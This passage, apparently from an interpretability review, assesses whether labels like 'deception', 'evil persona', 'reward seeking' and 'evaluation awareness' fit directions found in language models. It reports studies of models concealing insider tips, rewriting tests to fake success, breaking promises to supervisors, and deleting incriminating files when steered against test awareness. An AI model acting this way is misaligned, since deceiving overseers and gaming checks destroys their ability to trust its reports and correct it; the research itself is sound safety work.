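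These comparisons are weaker than they look. Every control latent came from the "deception" list, which Lim and colleagues had assembled from latents that could flip the model's answer. The tests can therefore show that some latents on the list have stronger effects than others, but not that latents about secrecy have stronger effects than unrelated ones. The steering formula also favours the chosen ten. It changes a latent's activation from x to x + 5x or x − 5x, which has no effect when x is zero. The chosen ten fired on the most prompts, so the controls would more often have been inactive. Finally, even if the chosen group beats all 28 control pairs, the lowest possible p-value from ranking them is 1/29, or about 0.03. With 100 control groups it is about 0.01.

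The labels on the individual latents may still be right. There is reasonably good evidence that some latents about secrecy affect whether this model reveals a secret. The mislabelling happened later, when the name for the whole set changed from "secrecy" to "deception".

### Misleading someone in particular

Shkolnikov asks what more a mechanism would have to do to count as deceptive. A machine could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it would trade and not admit it. Anyone who read only those transcripts would think it was lying, but the machine never chose a false report because of what it would make somebody believe.

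On this account, a model's false statement is deceptive only if the model preferred the false answer before sampling and that preference depends on the advantage of misleading the recipient. The first condition rules out answers that the model ranked lower but random sampling selected, and the second rules out mistakes.

Shkolnikov tested this in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B with a version of Scheurer's trading scenario. The model plays a trading system that has used a tip about a merger and then has to say whether it received non-public information. In one version, its manager doesn't know where the idea for the trade came from. In the other, the manager already knows about the tip, so a false report can't mislead her about it. With the payoff held neutral, the preference for concealment was higher when the manager didn't know, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen.

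This is better evidence of deception than the lies about snails and slugs, because it shows that the recipient's ignorance makes a difference. But the size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. The differences were 59 and 25 points with a positive wording, but only 8 points and 1 point with a negative one. A follow-up on how to describe Amy's beliefs was inconclusive, and checks on whether the models had registered the financial payoffs failed in the conditions that mattered most. So the experiments are evidence that the models' answers depended on what Amy knew, but they don't establish that the models were protecting their profits.

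Shkolnikov didn't steer any latents, but the two versions of the scenario would make a good test of a "deception" latent. It should be more active when Amy doesn't know about the tip. Copying its value from that version into the one where Amy knows should make Gemma more inclined to conceal the tip, by up to 33 points if the latent accounts for the whole effect. There is no obvious reason for a latent that represents deception as a topic, or secrecy, to pass this test, since both versions involve the same tip and the same question. The snail game allows a similar comparison. If a referee has already announced that the model is the leader of the slugs, claiming to be a snail can't fool anyone. A model that makes the claim anyway is probably following the role it has been given.

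This test would not show where the strategy came from. Shkolnikov compared prompts that gave Alpha a motive for concealment with prompts that also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding that instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. A latent could therefore track whom the model is misleading, and so deserve the label "deception", even if the plan to mislead them came from the prompt.

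## Is the direction behind emergent misalignment an "evil persona"?

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from one narrow training task to unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself. One explanation is that the model takes on the character of someone who would write insecure code with bad intent, and researchers have looked for a representation of that character in the model's activations.

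### How latent #10 became a "toxic persona"

Wang and colleagues began with 2.1 million latents, from an SAE trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model (the version before any chat training). They narrowed these down in four steps:

1. They trained nine copies of GPT-4o on bad data, which was either insecure code or obviously wrong advice in one of eight subjects.
2. They measured how much each latent's average activation on 44 prompts rose after this training, and kept the top 1,000. A latent's number is its rank in this list.
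3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
4. They tuned the strength separately for those 40 and kept the ten with the strongest effects.

To name latent #10, the strongest of the ten, Wang and colleagues first looked at the web texts that activate it most. These are largely quotations from morally dubious people, such as German airmen laughing about the places they had attacked. In chat logs, the latent activates most on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The tokens nearest to its decoder vector include "killing", "attackers" and "executions", though also "/car" and "allot". When they steered GPT-4o with the latent, the model answered like a comically evil character, for example proposing ritual sacrifice when asked to design a religion.

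The main evidence for the word "persona" is a test with 15,000 jailbreaks and 15,000 ordinary instructions. Some jailbreaks give the model a transgressive character to play, while others use a different excuse, such as historical research. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak activated the latent more strongly than an ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and more strongly than another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time. The comparison between jailbreaks is better evidence because all jailbreaks are attempts to get round the rules, but only some supply a character. But the test included no harmless characters, such as pirates or librarians. If they also activated the latent, "role-play" would be a better label and "toxic" would be wrong.

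The top texts could also fit milder names. One is a newspaper report on an award for sexist remarks, which quotes the offenders to mock them. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), which announced the research, shows the same airmen alongside a story about a girl scheming to make Harry Potter marry her. The announcement calls the latent "misaligned persona". Wang and colleagues describe #10 in their list of the ten latents as "toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships", which doesn't mention a character.

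Their grading method may also have favoured villainous characters. The grader could reject an answer as satirical or absurd, but it was instructed not to reject harmful or evil answers on those grounds, even if the model seemed to be joking. This rule is sensible for a safety test, but it means that a high misalignment score could reflect either real malice or parody.

### The other nine latents

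The other strong latents don't seem to represent villains, which we might not expect if an evil persona caused emergent misalignment. Four concern sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice and one for descriptions of the opposite of common sense. Others fire on scathing reviews, understatement in fiction, fan fiction and fiction in general. The last, #573, fires on first-person reflective prose and dialogue. Wang and colleagues call three of the sarcasm latents "sarcastic personas" because they fire most on instructions to be a sarcastic assistant, but the "miscellaneous fiction" latent is harder to interpret as a persona.

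Latent #10 also fails to produce some of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Steering GPT-4o with it made the model recommend more illegal actions but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with the sarcasm latent, #31, could reduce accuracy. A villain can be right about the facts, so this result is compatible with the name of latent #10, but it fits less well with the claim that the latent explains the misalignment, because most of the misaligned models had been trained on wrong answers. Wang and colleagues compared the mix of misbehaviour in each trained model with the mix that each latent produced, and found that no single latent matched any of the models.

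Activity in latent #10 doesn't guarantee toxic behaviour either. Training GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests made the latent more active, but the model still scored 0% for misalignment. The paper suggests using the latent as an early warning, since this model had become more deceptive in other tests. That may be a good use for it, but a latent that becomes more active with cheating as well as cruelty might need a broader name than "toxic persona".

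### A "provocative" latent

A latent can become more active during bad training without contributing to the bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore chose latents by *attribution*, which estimates how much an answer depends on a latent. They imagine resetting the activation's component along the latent's decoder direction d to its average value. If a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation, and g is the gradient of the loss (which is high when the model finds an answer unlikely), the loss should rise by about

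δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

They compute δ for a misaligned answer and for an aligned answer to the same prompt, then subtract. Suppose the activation is 3 units further along d than average, and g·d is −0.2 for the misaligned answer and 0.1 for the aligned one. Then δ is 0.6 for the misaligned answer and −0.3 for the aligned one, a difference of 0.9. Resetting the direction would multiply the odds of the misaligned answer against the aligned one by about e^−0.9, or 0.41. (This assumes that the gradient stays constant over the whole change, which is only roughly true.)

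Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information, and to 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same latent ranked first both times. Steering with it also had the largest effect of any latent they tested, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The 53% must be percentage points, because the model they steered showed no misalignment before steering.

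GPT-5 described the texts that activate this latent as long-form political argument, and the texts that steering produces as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named the latent "provocative", after the steered texts rather than the texts that activate it. "Evil persona" would be a worse fit, because a villain has no obvious reason to tell users that they are right. A tendency to overstate things might explain both effects, since it could lead a model to endorse a mistaken belief too warmly as well as produce outrageous statements. The latent's nearest tokens, which include "EVERYTHING", "utterly" and "unequiv", fit this explanation.

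It would be easy to assume that this is latent #10 under a new name, but the published descriptions suggest otherwise:

| | "Toxic persona" (#10) | "Provocative" |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | quotations from dubious characters, persona jailbreaks | political argument |
| Nearest tokens | killing, attackers, executions, assault | outrage, screaming, revolt, evil |
| Style when steered | comic-book villain | incendiary rhetoric |

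The published lists of nearest tokens for the provocative latent and the toxic persona latent have no entry in common. The latents can't be matched by number either, because Dupre la Tour and Mossing number latents by attribution, and their own #10 is closest to "pathetic". They don't state how the provocative latent relates to the toxic persona, or whether it comes from the same SAE. The cosine between the two decoder vectors would show whether the latents represent the same direction. If they are different latents from the same SAE, the toxic persona was probably among the hundred latents with the largest rise in activation. The provocative latent was more effective than any of the others in that group at steering towards misalignment.

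### Latents that protect against misalignment

Bad training also makes some latents less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most in the GPT-4o experiments. The latent with the largest drop, #-1, was also the most effective at reversing the misalignment. Increasing its activation brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model.

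This latent has two names in the same post. It is called "explanatory content" in the list of latents because it fires on instructional and consumer advice. Later it is called "assistant persona" because, in conversations, it fires more strongly than any other latent on the token that opens the assistant's reply. Raising it makes answers clear, neutral and practical, while lowering it makes them creative and whimsical. Both names fit this evidence, as would "plain explanatory style".

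The other nine latents that best restored good behaviour include several for giving advice, but also ones for formal documents, quotations in official announcements, and sad news. The effect of the sad news latent probably doesn't mean that the misaligned models lacked grief. The other list includes latents for sarcasm, fan fiction and scathing reviews, so the contrast between the two lists looks as much like one between sober and unserious writing as one between good and evil characters.

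If emergent misalignment were only a loss of sobriety, lowering the protective latents in the original model should have produced it, but many of them barely induced misalignment when researchers lowered them. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned-persona latents actively drive misalignment while the assistant latents protect against it. That seems reasonable, although it leaves open whether the "persona" latents add a character, a tone or a subject.

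### Evil, opposites and nonsense in smaller models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, ran a similar search in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after training them on bad medical advice. They averaged the activations just before the model's reply, subtracted the original model's average from the trained model's, and looked for latents whose decoder vectors pointed the same way as the difference. From the top 200 in each model, they chose ten that seemed relevant. Setting those ten to zero reduced misalignment considerably but didn't eliminate it.

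One Llama latent fits the evil-persona explanation well. It fires on jailbreaks that ask for an evil alter ego, and steering with it made the model say it wished for a nuclear meltdown. But another of the ten fires on "AntiGPT" jailbreaks, which tell the model to do the opposite of what it normally would, and on opposites and antonyms in general. A model trained on bad advice might have learned to do the opposite of what a good assistant does. That would make it harmful on many subjects without giving it a persona, and would explain the factual errors that #10 doesn't cause. A third latent fires on requests for nonsense. When Arditi and Chen steered with it and asked how to make a quick buck, the model recommended folding a paper clip 17 times to open a rift in time.

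They also trained both models on good medical advice, as a control. In Llama, this also strengthened many of the chosen latents, though less than bad advice did. Arditi and Chen found this surprising and suggested, with very low confidence, that chat training normally suppresses these latents and that any further training slightly weakens that suppression. A commenter who had worked on the original emergent-misalignment paper proposed that narrow training makes a model worse at everything, including identifying what an assistant is supposed to do.

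If training on good advice also strengthens an "evil persona" latent, we can't conclude from the rise alone that a model has become more evil. The difference between models trained on bad advice and those trained on good advice is more informative, and Vetter and colleagues used it to choose their latents. The problem seems smaller in GPT-4o, where the rise in latent #10 separated every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined from every aligned one.

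Vetter and colleagues' best latent, the "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" in Gemma 3, also shows signs of role-play. When they raised it, the model presented itself as a "harmful assistant" with cruel plans, but sometimes added that the plans were hypothetical. A model playing a villain might add that disclaimer, but a malicious agent would have little reason to. Among a million web documents, the ones that most activated the latent featured dark, villainous characters, many of them fictional.

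### The "evil" vector

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) had instead started with the name "evil" and derived a direction from it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes and adapts the method. One system prompt tells the model to be evil, and an opposing one tells it not to be. Each instruction is phrased 5 ways and paired with 20 questions, which gives 100 answers per side. A judge model scores every answer for the trait and for coherence, and researchers compute a contrastive direction from the answers that pass.

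According to Nadaf, the vectors predict how training will change a model's traits, and steering along them strengthens or weakens those traits. Chen and colleagues also reported limits. The vectors could flag bad answers before the model wrote them, but mostly by distinguishing different kinds of prompt, and they did this less well among prompts of the same kind. The negative traits tended to change together. When the researchers penalised movement along a trait's vector during training, the model came to express the trait through other directions.

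Like the instructed lies discussed earlier, this method confounds a trait with an instruction to display it. The judge doesn't remove the confound, because it keeps only the answers in which the model followed the instruction. The label "told to be evil" therefore fits how the vector is built as well as "evil" does. The vector mostly distinguishes between kinds of prompt, as we would expect if it partly tracks the instruction.

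Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide some evidence against that rival. They studied base models, which haven't learned to follow instructions, so they replaced the instruction to be evil with a description of a man called Alex who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue his story. A vector from a version of OLMo-3 7B that had completed only 0.22% of its pretraining could still steer the finished chat model towards evil answers. Since they made that vector without an instruction to be evil, "portraying a malicious character" fits it better. The result also supports the idea that chat models inherit such characters from pretraining.

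These early vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining. That is far above chance, but most of each vector's squared length is still unshared. The researchers also tried other ways of eliciting the traits. Every method gave a direction that worked, but each brought out a different facet of the persona. "The evil vector" is therefore a family of directions that vary with the prompts.

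The alternative label "caricatured villain" is harder to rule out. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts persona vectors, defines evil as seeking to harm and manipulate people out of malice and hatred, and taking satisfaction in their pain. That description fits many cartoon villains but few real wrongdoers. Models may exaggerate further when they act it out. In an example from *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had to portray two cold, manipulative schemers and made them snarl and shove, although GLM-4.6 wrote a subtle battle of wits from the same scenario. A vector built from snarling villains might miss a courteous fraud, like the one who wrote to the pensioner in the earlier example. Testing the vector on polite malice and on theatrical but harmless menace would separate the two labels.

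### The same direction in different models

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a direction without naming a character. They subtracted a misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. They repeated this for several models, each trained on a different narrow dataset, and Nadaf reports that the resulting directions had cosines above 0.8 with one another in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut its misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models trained with other data and methods cut misalignment by 90% in one case and 78% in another.

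*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) extends this to attention heads. It compared three versions of Qwen2.5 3B, each given different harmful training. Three of the five most important heads were in the same positions in all three, and activations from one version could partly replace another's.

These results are good evidence that different bad datasets do something similar inside a model, but much weaker evidence for any particular name for the direction. Like any contrastive direction, Soligo and colleagues' could mix several things, such as malice, violence, recklessness and a provocative tone. If every misaligned model had the same mixture, the directions would agree just as closely. All of their models started from the same checkpoint, which may partly explain the agreement. Soligo and colleagues caution that one effective direction doesn't rule out a more complex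 representation.

### The best case for a persona

The persona reading's one large advantage over its rivals is that it explains why the misalignment is broad. Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns to write as a variety of characters during pretraining. Some of these characters are more likely than others to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens them. The model then also shows their other habits, including ones that were not in the training data. OpenAI describes this as asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere.

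Several results fit this account. When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with latent #10, the text in all the bad-advice datasets became more probable, and the text in almost all the good-advice datasets became less probable. Training on bad advice therefore directly favours activating the latent. This is hard to reconcile with the latent's failure to cause factual errors, unless it mainly raises the probability of the reckless parts of the advice. They also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. The model became misaligned even though this training included no examples of a villain's writing, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned characters such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona".

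Nadaf's experiments provide the strongest support. Nadaf had Qwen2.5 14B read the same response twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this for four subjects, found four main directions for each, and fixed the result before training any misaligned model.

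Removing these directions throughout training on bad data reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the model without this training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers, while a random vector of the same size produced none. These directions can't be a by-product of the training, whereas those in most earlier studies could have been, because they were found by examining a model that was already misaligned.

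The evidence still has gaps. The model trained with the directions removed did not give the bad advice it was trained to give, so the intervention may have removed its capacity to play a bad character, or much of what it was learning. When Nadaf removed the directions from an already misaligned model, only 36% of the misalignment went away. Nadaf also compared the directions with a set built from contrasts in writing style, and found an overlap of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small but well above chance. Nadaf's example of a style contrast is formal against casual language, and a comparison of that kind wouldn't rule out "provocative" or "sarcastic" as labels for the directions.

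### One character or several?

A single evil character should behave roughly the same way whichever dataset brought it out. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this by training separate copies of Qwen2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. The models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice picked the misaligned AI in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice picked the aligned AI every time, although they also gave harmful answers.

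A deceptive, malicious model would also claim to be good, so these answers don't rule out malice. But then three of the datasets would have produced a persona that boasts of its malice and the other three one that hides it, and the label "evil persona" doesn't predict which will appear. The models that claimed to be aligned also tended to deny having written their harmful answers. The one trained on insecure code recognised only 14% of its most harmful answers as its own, compared with 97% of its harmless ones.

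In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) suggest that bad training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to play 100 different people and answer a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Without role-play, most of the insecure-code models still rated care and fairness highly, whereas the original models rated them low when told to play toxic characters. Costa and Vicente conclude that the "toxic persona" latent could reflect either a dark character or a failure to maintain any coherent character. However, much of the shift to extreme answers also occurred after training on secure code, and a character can be cruel in conversation while claiming to value kindness on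 a questionnaire.

The evidence supports the word "persona" better than "evil". Nadaf's results make it likely that emergent misalignment draws on something the model already uses to represent who is speaking, at least in Qwen2.5 14B. But the speaker in those prompts was reckless, not malicious, and adding the reckless directions was enough to produce answers that a judge scored as misaligned. "Reckless speaker" is therefore a serious alternative to "evil persona", and it also fits a model trained on thousands of examples of careless advice. For latent #10, "transgressive character, often a comic villain" fits the published evidence better than "evil" does. In GPT-4o, latents for sarcasm, provocation and fiction can also produce emergent misalignment, so it is wrong to speak of a single direction behind it.

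## Are "reward seeking" and "evaluation awareness" the right names for the directions found?

Unlike "evil persona", which describes what a model is like, "reward seeking" and "evaluation awareness" ascribe a motive and a belief, which people use to predict what a model will do next. A model that is honest only because it thinks honesty earns reward may stop being honest when nobody is grading it. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour after release.

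*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by deleting the tests that a program fails. *Reward seeking* is about why the model acts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor after release.

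Neither implies the other, as the team's blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out. A model may have learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" without ever considering what the grader wants. A reward seeker may do honest work because it believes that honest work scores best. So a direction that controls cheating hasn't yet earned the name "reward seeking". (Even the "toxic persona" latent became more active when GPT-4o learned to cheat on coding tests.)

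### A "shortcut" direction that follows hacking

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test, and the models could overwrite the function that ran the tests. At first they rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the new ones. They then went back to honest attempts, which rarely succeeded, and after about 25 training steps began replacing the tests with lines that only printed a success message. After training, Phi cheated 99.9% of the time and Llama 78.9%.

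To see what the models represented while this happened, Wu and Tang computed contrastive directions for "shortcut", "deception" and "evaluation awareness", each from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. The shortcut reading rose with the rate of hacking and stayed flat in models that couldn't edit the tests. A randomly chosen hack had a higher shortcut reading than a randomly chosen honest attempt 97% of the time. The deception reading rose only modestly, and the evaluation-awareness reading rose in Phi but hardly in Llama. Wu and Tang take this to suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking rather than as a deliberate or evaluator-aware strategy.

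The comparison does rule out verbosity, formality and code style as explanations, because directions for them separated hacks from honest attempts only 51% to 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. But the example sentences that Wu and Tang print make their conclusion doubtful. All three "shortcut" examples are about scores, not ordinary shortcuts such as skipping the proofreading. In one, the speaker plans to close support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, while the speaker in the matching sentence fixes the underlying problem. "Gaming a score" describes these examples better than "shortcut" does, and it is much closer in meaning to reward seeking.

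Wu and Tang define "evaluation awareness" as awareness that an automated evaluator will check the output, but the printed examples for this direction are about performing for an observer or having one's ethics probed. A model could know exactly how a test function works without representing anyone as judging its character, so the weak result for this direction doesn't show that the models ignored the evaluator.

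The shortcut direction could also be labelled "code that edits tests", since none of the control directions concerned test editing. Wu and Tang describe reading the activation at the prompt's last token, but that would give every answer to the same prompt the same reading. They presumably read it at the end of the answer, which in a hack often comes just after the rewritten tests. They could check this label with user requests to replace an outdated test, which call for the same kind of code without any cheating.

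The interventions don't settle whether the names are right. Removing the direction's positive component while the models wrote their training answers lowered the final hacking rate only to 72.3% in Phi and 53.4% in Llama. Using the reading as a penalty during training lowered it much further, to 24.9% and 15.1%. But a penalty based on another model's assessment of whether an answer exploited the evaluator achieved 31.6% and 23.6% without using any direction. The penalty on the reading works because the reading identifies hacks, and it could do that whichever of these names was correct.

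### A "cheating" direction, or a "hard task" direction?

*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, describes a "cheating direction" in a coding model. It uses ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks by Zhong and colleagues in which the tests contradict the written instructions, so any program that passes must violate the instructions. Typical ways to cheat are writing the expected outputs directly into the program and rewriting the tests. Subtracting the direction had these effects on 103 tasks:

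| When the direction was subtracted | Cheated | Solved legitimately |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| While the model read the prompt | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| While it read and wrote | 1.0% | 13.5% |

Subtracting the direction while the model was reading cut cheating by 51% and legitimate solutions by 46%. The model may just have become worse at writing programs that work, honest or not. Subtracting the direction throughout cut cheating by 87% and legitimate solutions by 42%. General damage explains that result less well, but the drop in cheating was only from eight tasks to one.

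The thesis infers from the effect of steering during reading that the model commits to cheating before it writes anything. If so, the direction is unlikely to represent "test-editing code", because there is no such code in the activations yet. "This task is too hard" remains a serious alternative to "reward seeking". The model can detect difficulty from the prompt, and it has more reason to cheat when it can't find an honest solution. Subtracting a sense of difficulty could make the model cheat less and perhaps also work less carefully, which would explain the lost solutions. Testing the direction on easy tasks with an obvious way to cheat, or on hard tasks with no way to cheat, would help to distinguish the two labels.

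### Teaching two copies opposite facts

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measure reward seeking without looking at activations. They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer for-loops. The other learns the reverse. For a feature f, such as using list comprehensions, the measure is

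grader gap = (rate of f if the grader prefers f and users don't) − (rate of f if users prefer f and the grader doesn't)

The gap is positive if the model follows its grader and negative if it follows its users. In other versions, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law replaces the users. The documents describe what each party prefers but never how AI models respond, because the model might otherwise just imitate that behaviour.

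The measure needs a second party whose preferences conflict with the first's. It failed in early experiments, where Højmark and colleagues taught models about only one party's preferences at a time. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured Python comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. When two parties' preferences conflicted, the measure correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please, at least on short Python tasks. It also rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to reward-hack.

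The team then applied it to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

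These numbers are good evidence that the late checkpoint acts on beliefs about its grader. On coding style, the gaps between parties other than the grader stayed fairly flat during training, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to whatever it had read about. But the way the documents describe each party may also affect the model's choices. A sample document about the grader calls comprehensions a sign of Python expertise, and a model might follow expertise over popular taste. That wouldn't explain the broken promises, though. Højmark and colleagues caution that their results hold only for the kinds of task they tested, and that their measure can't distinguish valuing reward for its own sake from pursuing it to protect some other goal.

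The two copies would make an excellent test of a "reward seeking" direction, because they differ in what the grader wants and not in how tempting it is to cheat. Imagine removing a direction v from both copies of the late checkpoint. The last two rows of this table are invented:

| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |
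| v removed, if v promotes rule-breaking | 40% | 1% | 39 points | 68 |
| v removed, if v makes the model follow the grader | 30% | 30% | 0 points | 1 |

In the second row, removing v divides the odds of a broken promise by ten in both copies, so the ratio of the odds stays the same. The gap in percentage points still halves, which could be mistaken for a reduction in reward seeking. Højmark and colleagues mostly report their gaps in log-odds for this reason. In the third row, the copy that believes in an honest grader breaks *more* promises, which nobody would expect from a label like "cheating" or "shortcut". Coding style offers an even cleaner test, because a direction for reward seeking should affect whether a model uses single or double quotation marks whenever the model thinks the grader cares, and there is no reason for a direction for cheating to do so.

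### "Grader awareness" in Claude

The system card (a developer's published report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos 5 describes "grader awareness" directions that might be worth testing this way. Anthropic derived them by contrasting the prompt "The Assistant is writing code:" with three longer ones. The first adds that the Assistant is in training and will be graded, the second that it is exploiting the AI judge, and the third that it is using a style that exploits the judge. When researchers steered against these directions, the model less often flagged small decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct or declared that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell.

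The lower reward suggests that these directions help the model to please its grader, but steering mainly changed how the model presented its work, not how it solved the problem. A direction for "writing to impress" would be expected to cause the same changes, and one of the prompts comes close to asking for such writing. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, these habits became less common, but a separate measure of grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the training prompts must also encourage the habits. Anthropic also searched for grader awareness among the latents of its SAEs and couldn't find it. Moreover, a model can be aware of a grader without seeking its approval.

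### Cheating out of desperation

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives a different kind of explanation for cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. The vector for "desperate" is the average activation on the desperate stories minus the average across emotions. To reduce confounds, the researchers also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

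The emotion vectors passed some demanding checks. In one, a user reported taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The reading for "terrified" was higher in later layers when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, though only one digit differed. So the vectors respond to what a situation means, not only to emotional words.

Steering towards "desperate" increased reward hacking in coding tasks from about 5% to about 70%, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. According to The Decoder, the model sometimes cheated under "desperate" steering while its reasoning looked methodical and calm. This is evidence against relabelling the direction "frantic writing style", although "high stakes" or "running out of options" might still fit.

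The stories were about characters with emotions, not about models with graders, yet the vector had a large effect on cheating. A team that had found the same direction by contrasting cheating with honest work could easily have named it "reward seeking", and its steering results would have seemed to confirm the name. The result doesn't refute reward-seeking explanations in general, because desperation could increase cheating by giving the tests more influence over the model's behaviour. The opposite-facts measure could also test this. If steering towards "desperate" widened the grader gap for quotation marks, the vector would be acting partly through reward seeking. If steering only made both copies break more promises, the vector would probably be acting in some other way.

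The experiment also doesn't quite show that Claude cheats because it is desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, not a lasting state of the assistant. They also think some confounds from the stories probably remain.

### Steering against "evaluation awareness"

The "evaluation awareness" vector that raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate to about 8% was one of 14. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the highest rate any of them produced was 8–9%, and most produced either 1–5% or zero.

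Ten of the 14 vectors were SAE latents. None has a label about AI evaluations; the labels include "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text", "Rationalism and AI safety" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Researchers chose four of these latents because their activity on misalignment tests had increased over training. They found the other six by less systematic methods, such as looking at which latents were active when the model wrote that it was being tested. The remaining four vectors were contrastive directions, each computed from a single pair of prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Another contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" with one just having a conversation.

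The main test used 100 *honeypots*, invented scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Claude said it was being tested in more than 80% of them and never took the bait. Steering against any of the 14 vectors made it mention tests less often. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random latents of the same size, which reduced talk of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions at all. This is good evidence that the choice of direction mattered, at least for the latents. (The contrastive directions weren't scaled to the same size, so the control doesn't match them exactly.)

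Steering raised misalignment from zero to a few per cent on scenarios about sabotaging research, but it stayed at zero on scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic admits that its vectors might combine evaluation awareness with good behaviour, but thinks this less likely because neither the prompts nor the latents are about ethics. However, the "Fake or suspicious content" latent promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious", which weakens this argument because being suspicious of fraud is part of behaving well.

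The effect of the "testing" contrast also has another possible explanation, because subtracting it pushes the model towards having a conversation with a user. In Anthropic's example, the steered model began by saying it would be happy to help, worked through its routine tasks and deleted the incriminating files. A more eager, chatty assistant might do the same even if its evaluation awareness hadn't changed. Anthropic suggests that steering may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or made it reason less well.

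Steering changed the behavior of later models less. Hua observes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that when researchers steered Claude Opus 4.5 against similar directions, it talked about tests less often but its misalignment hardly changed. Anthropic had stopped training on prompts that resembled its honeypots, and Hua guesses that the newer model relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave. A reply to Hua suggests that steering might reduce talk of tests without changing the model's belief about whether it is being tested, by making it less inclined to say controversial things or less aware of what influences its decisions.

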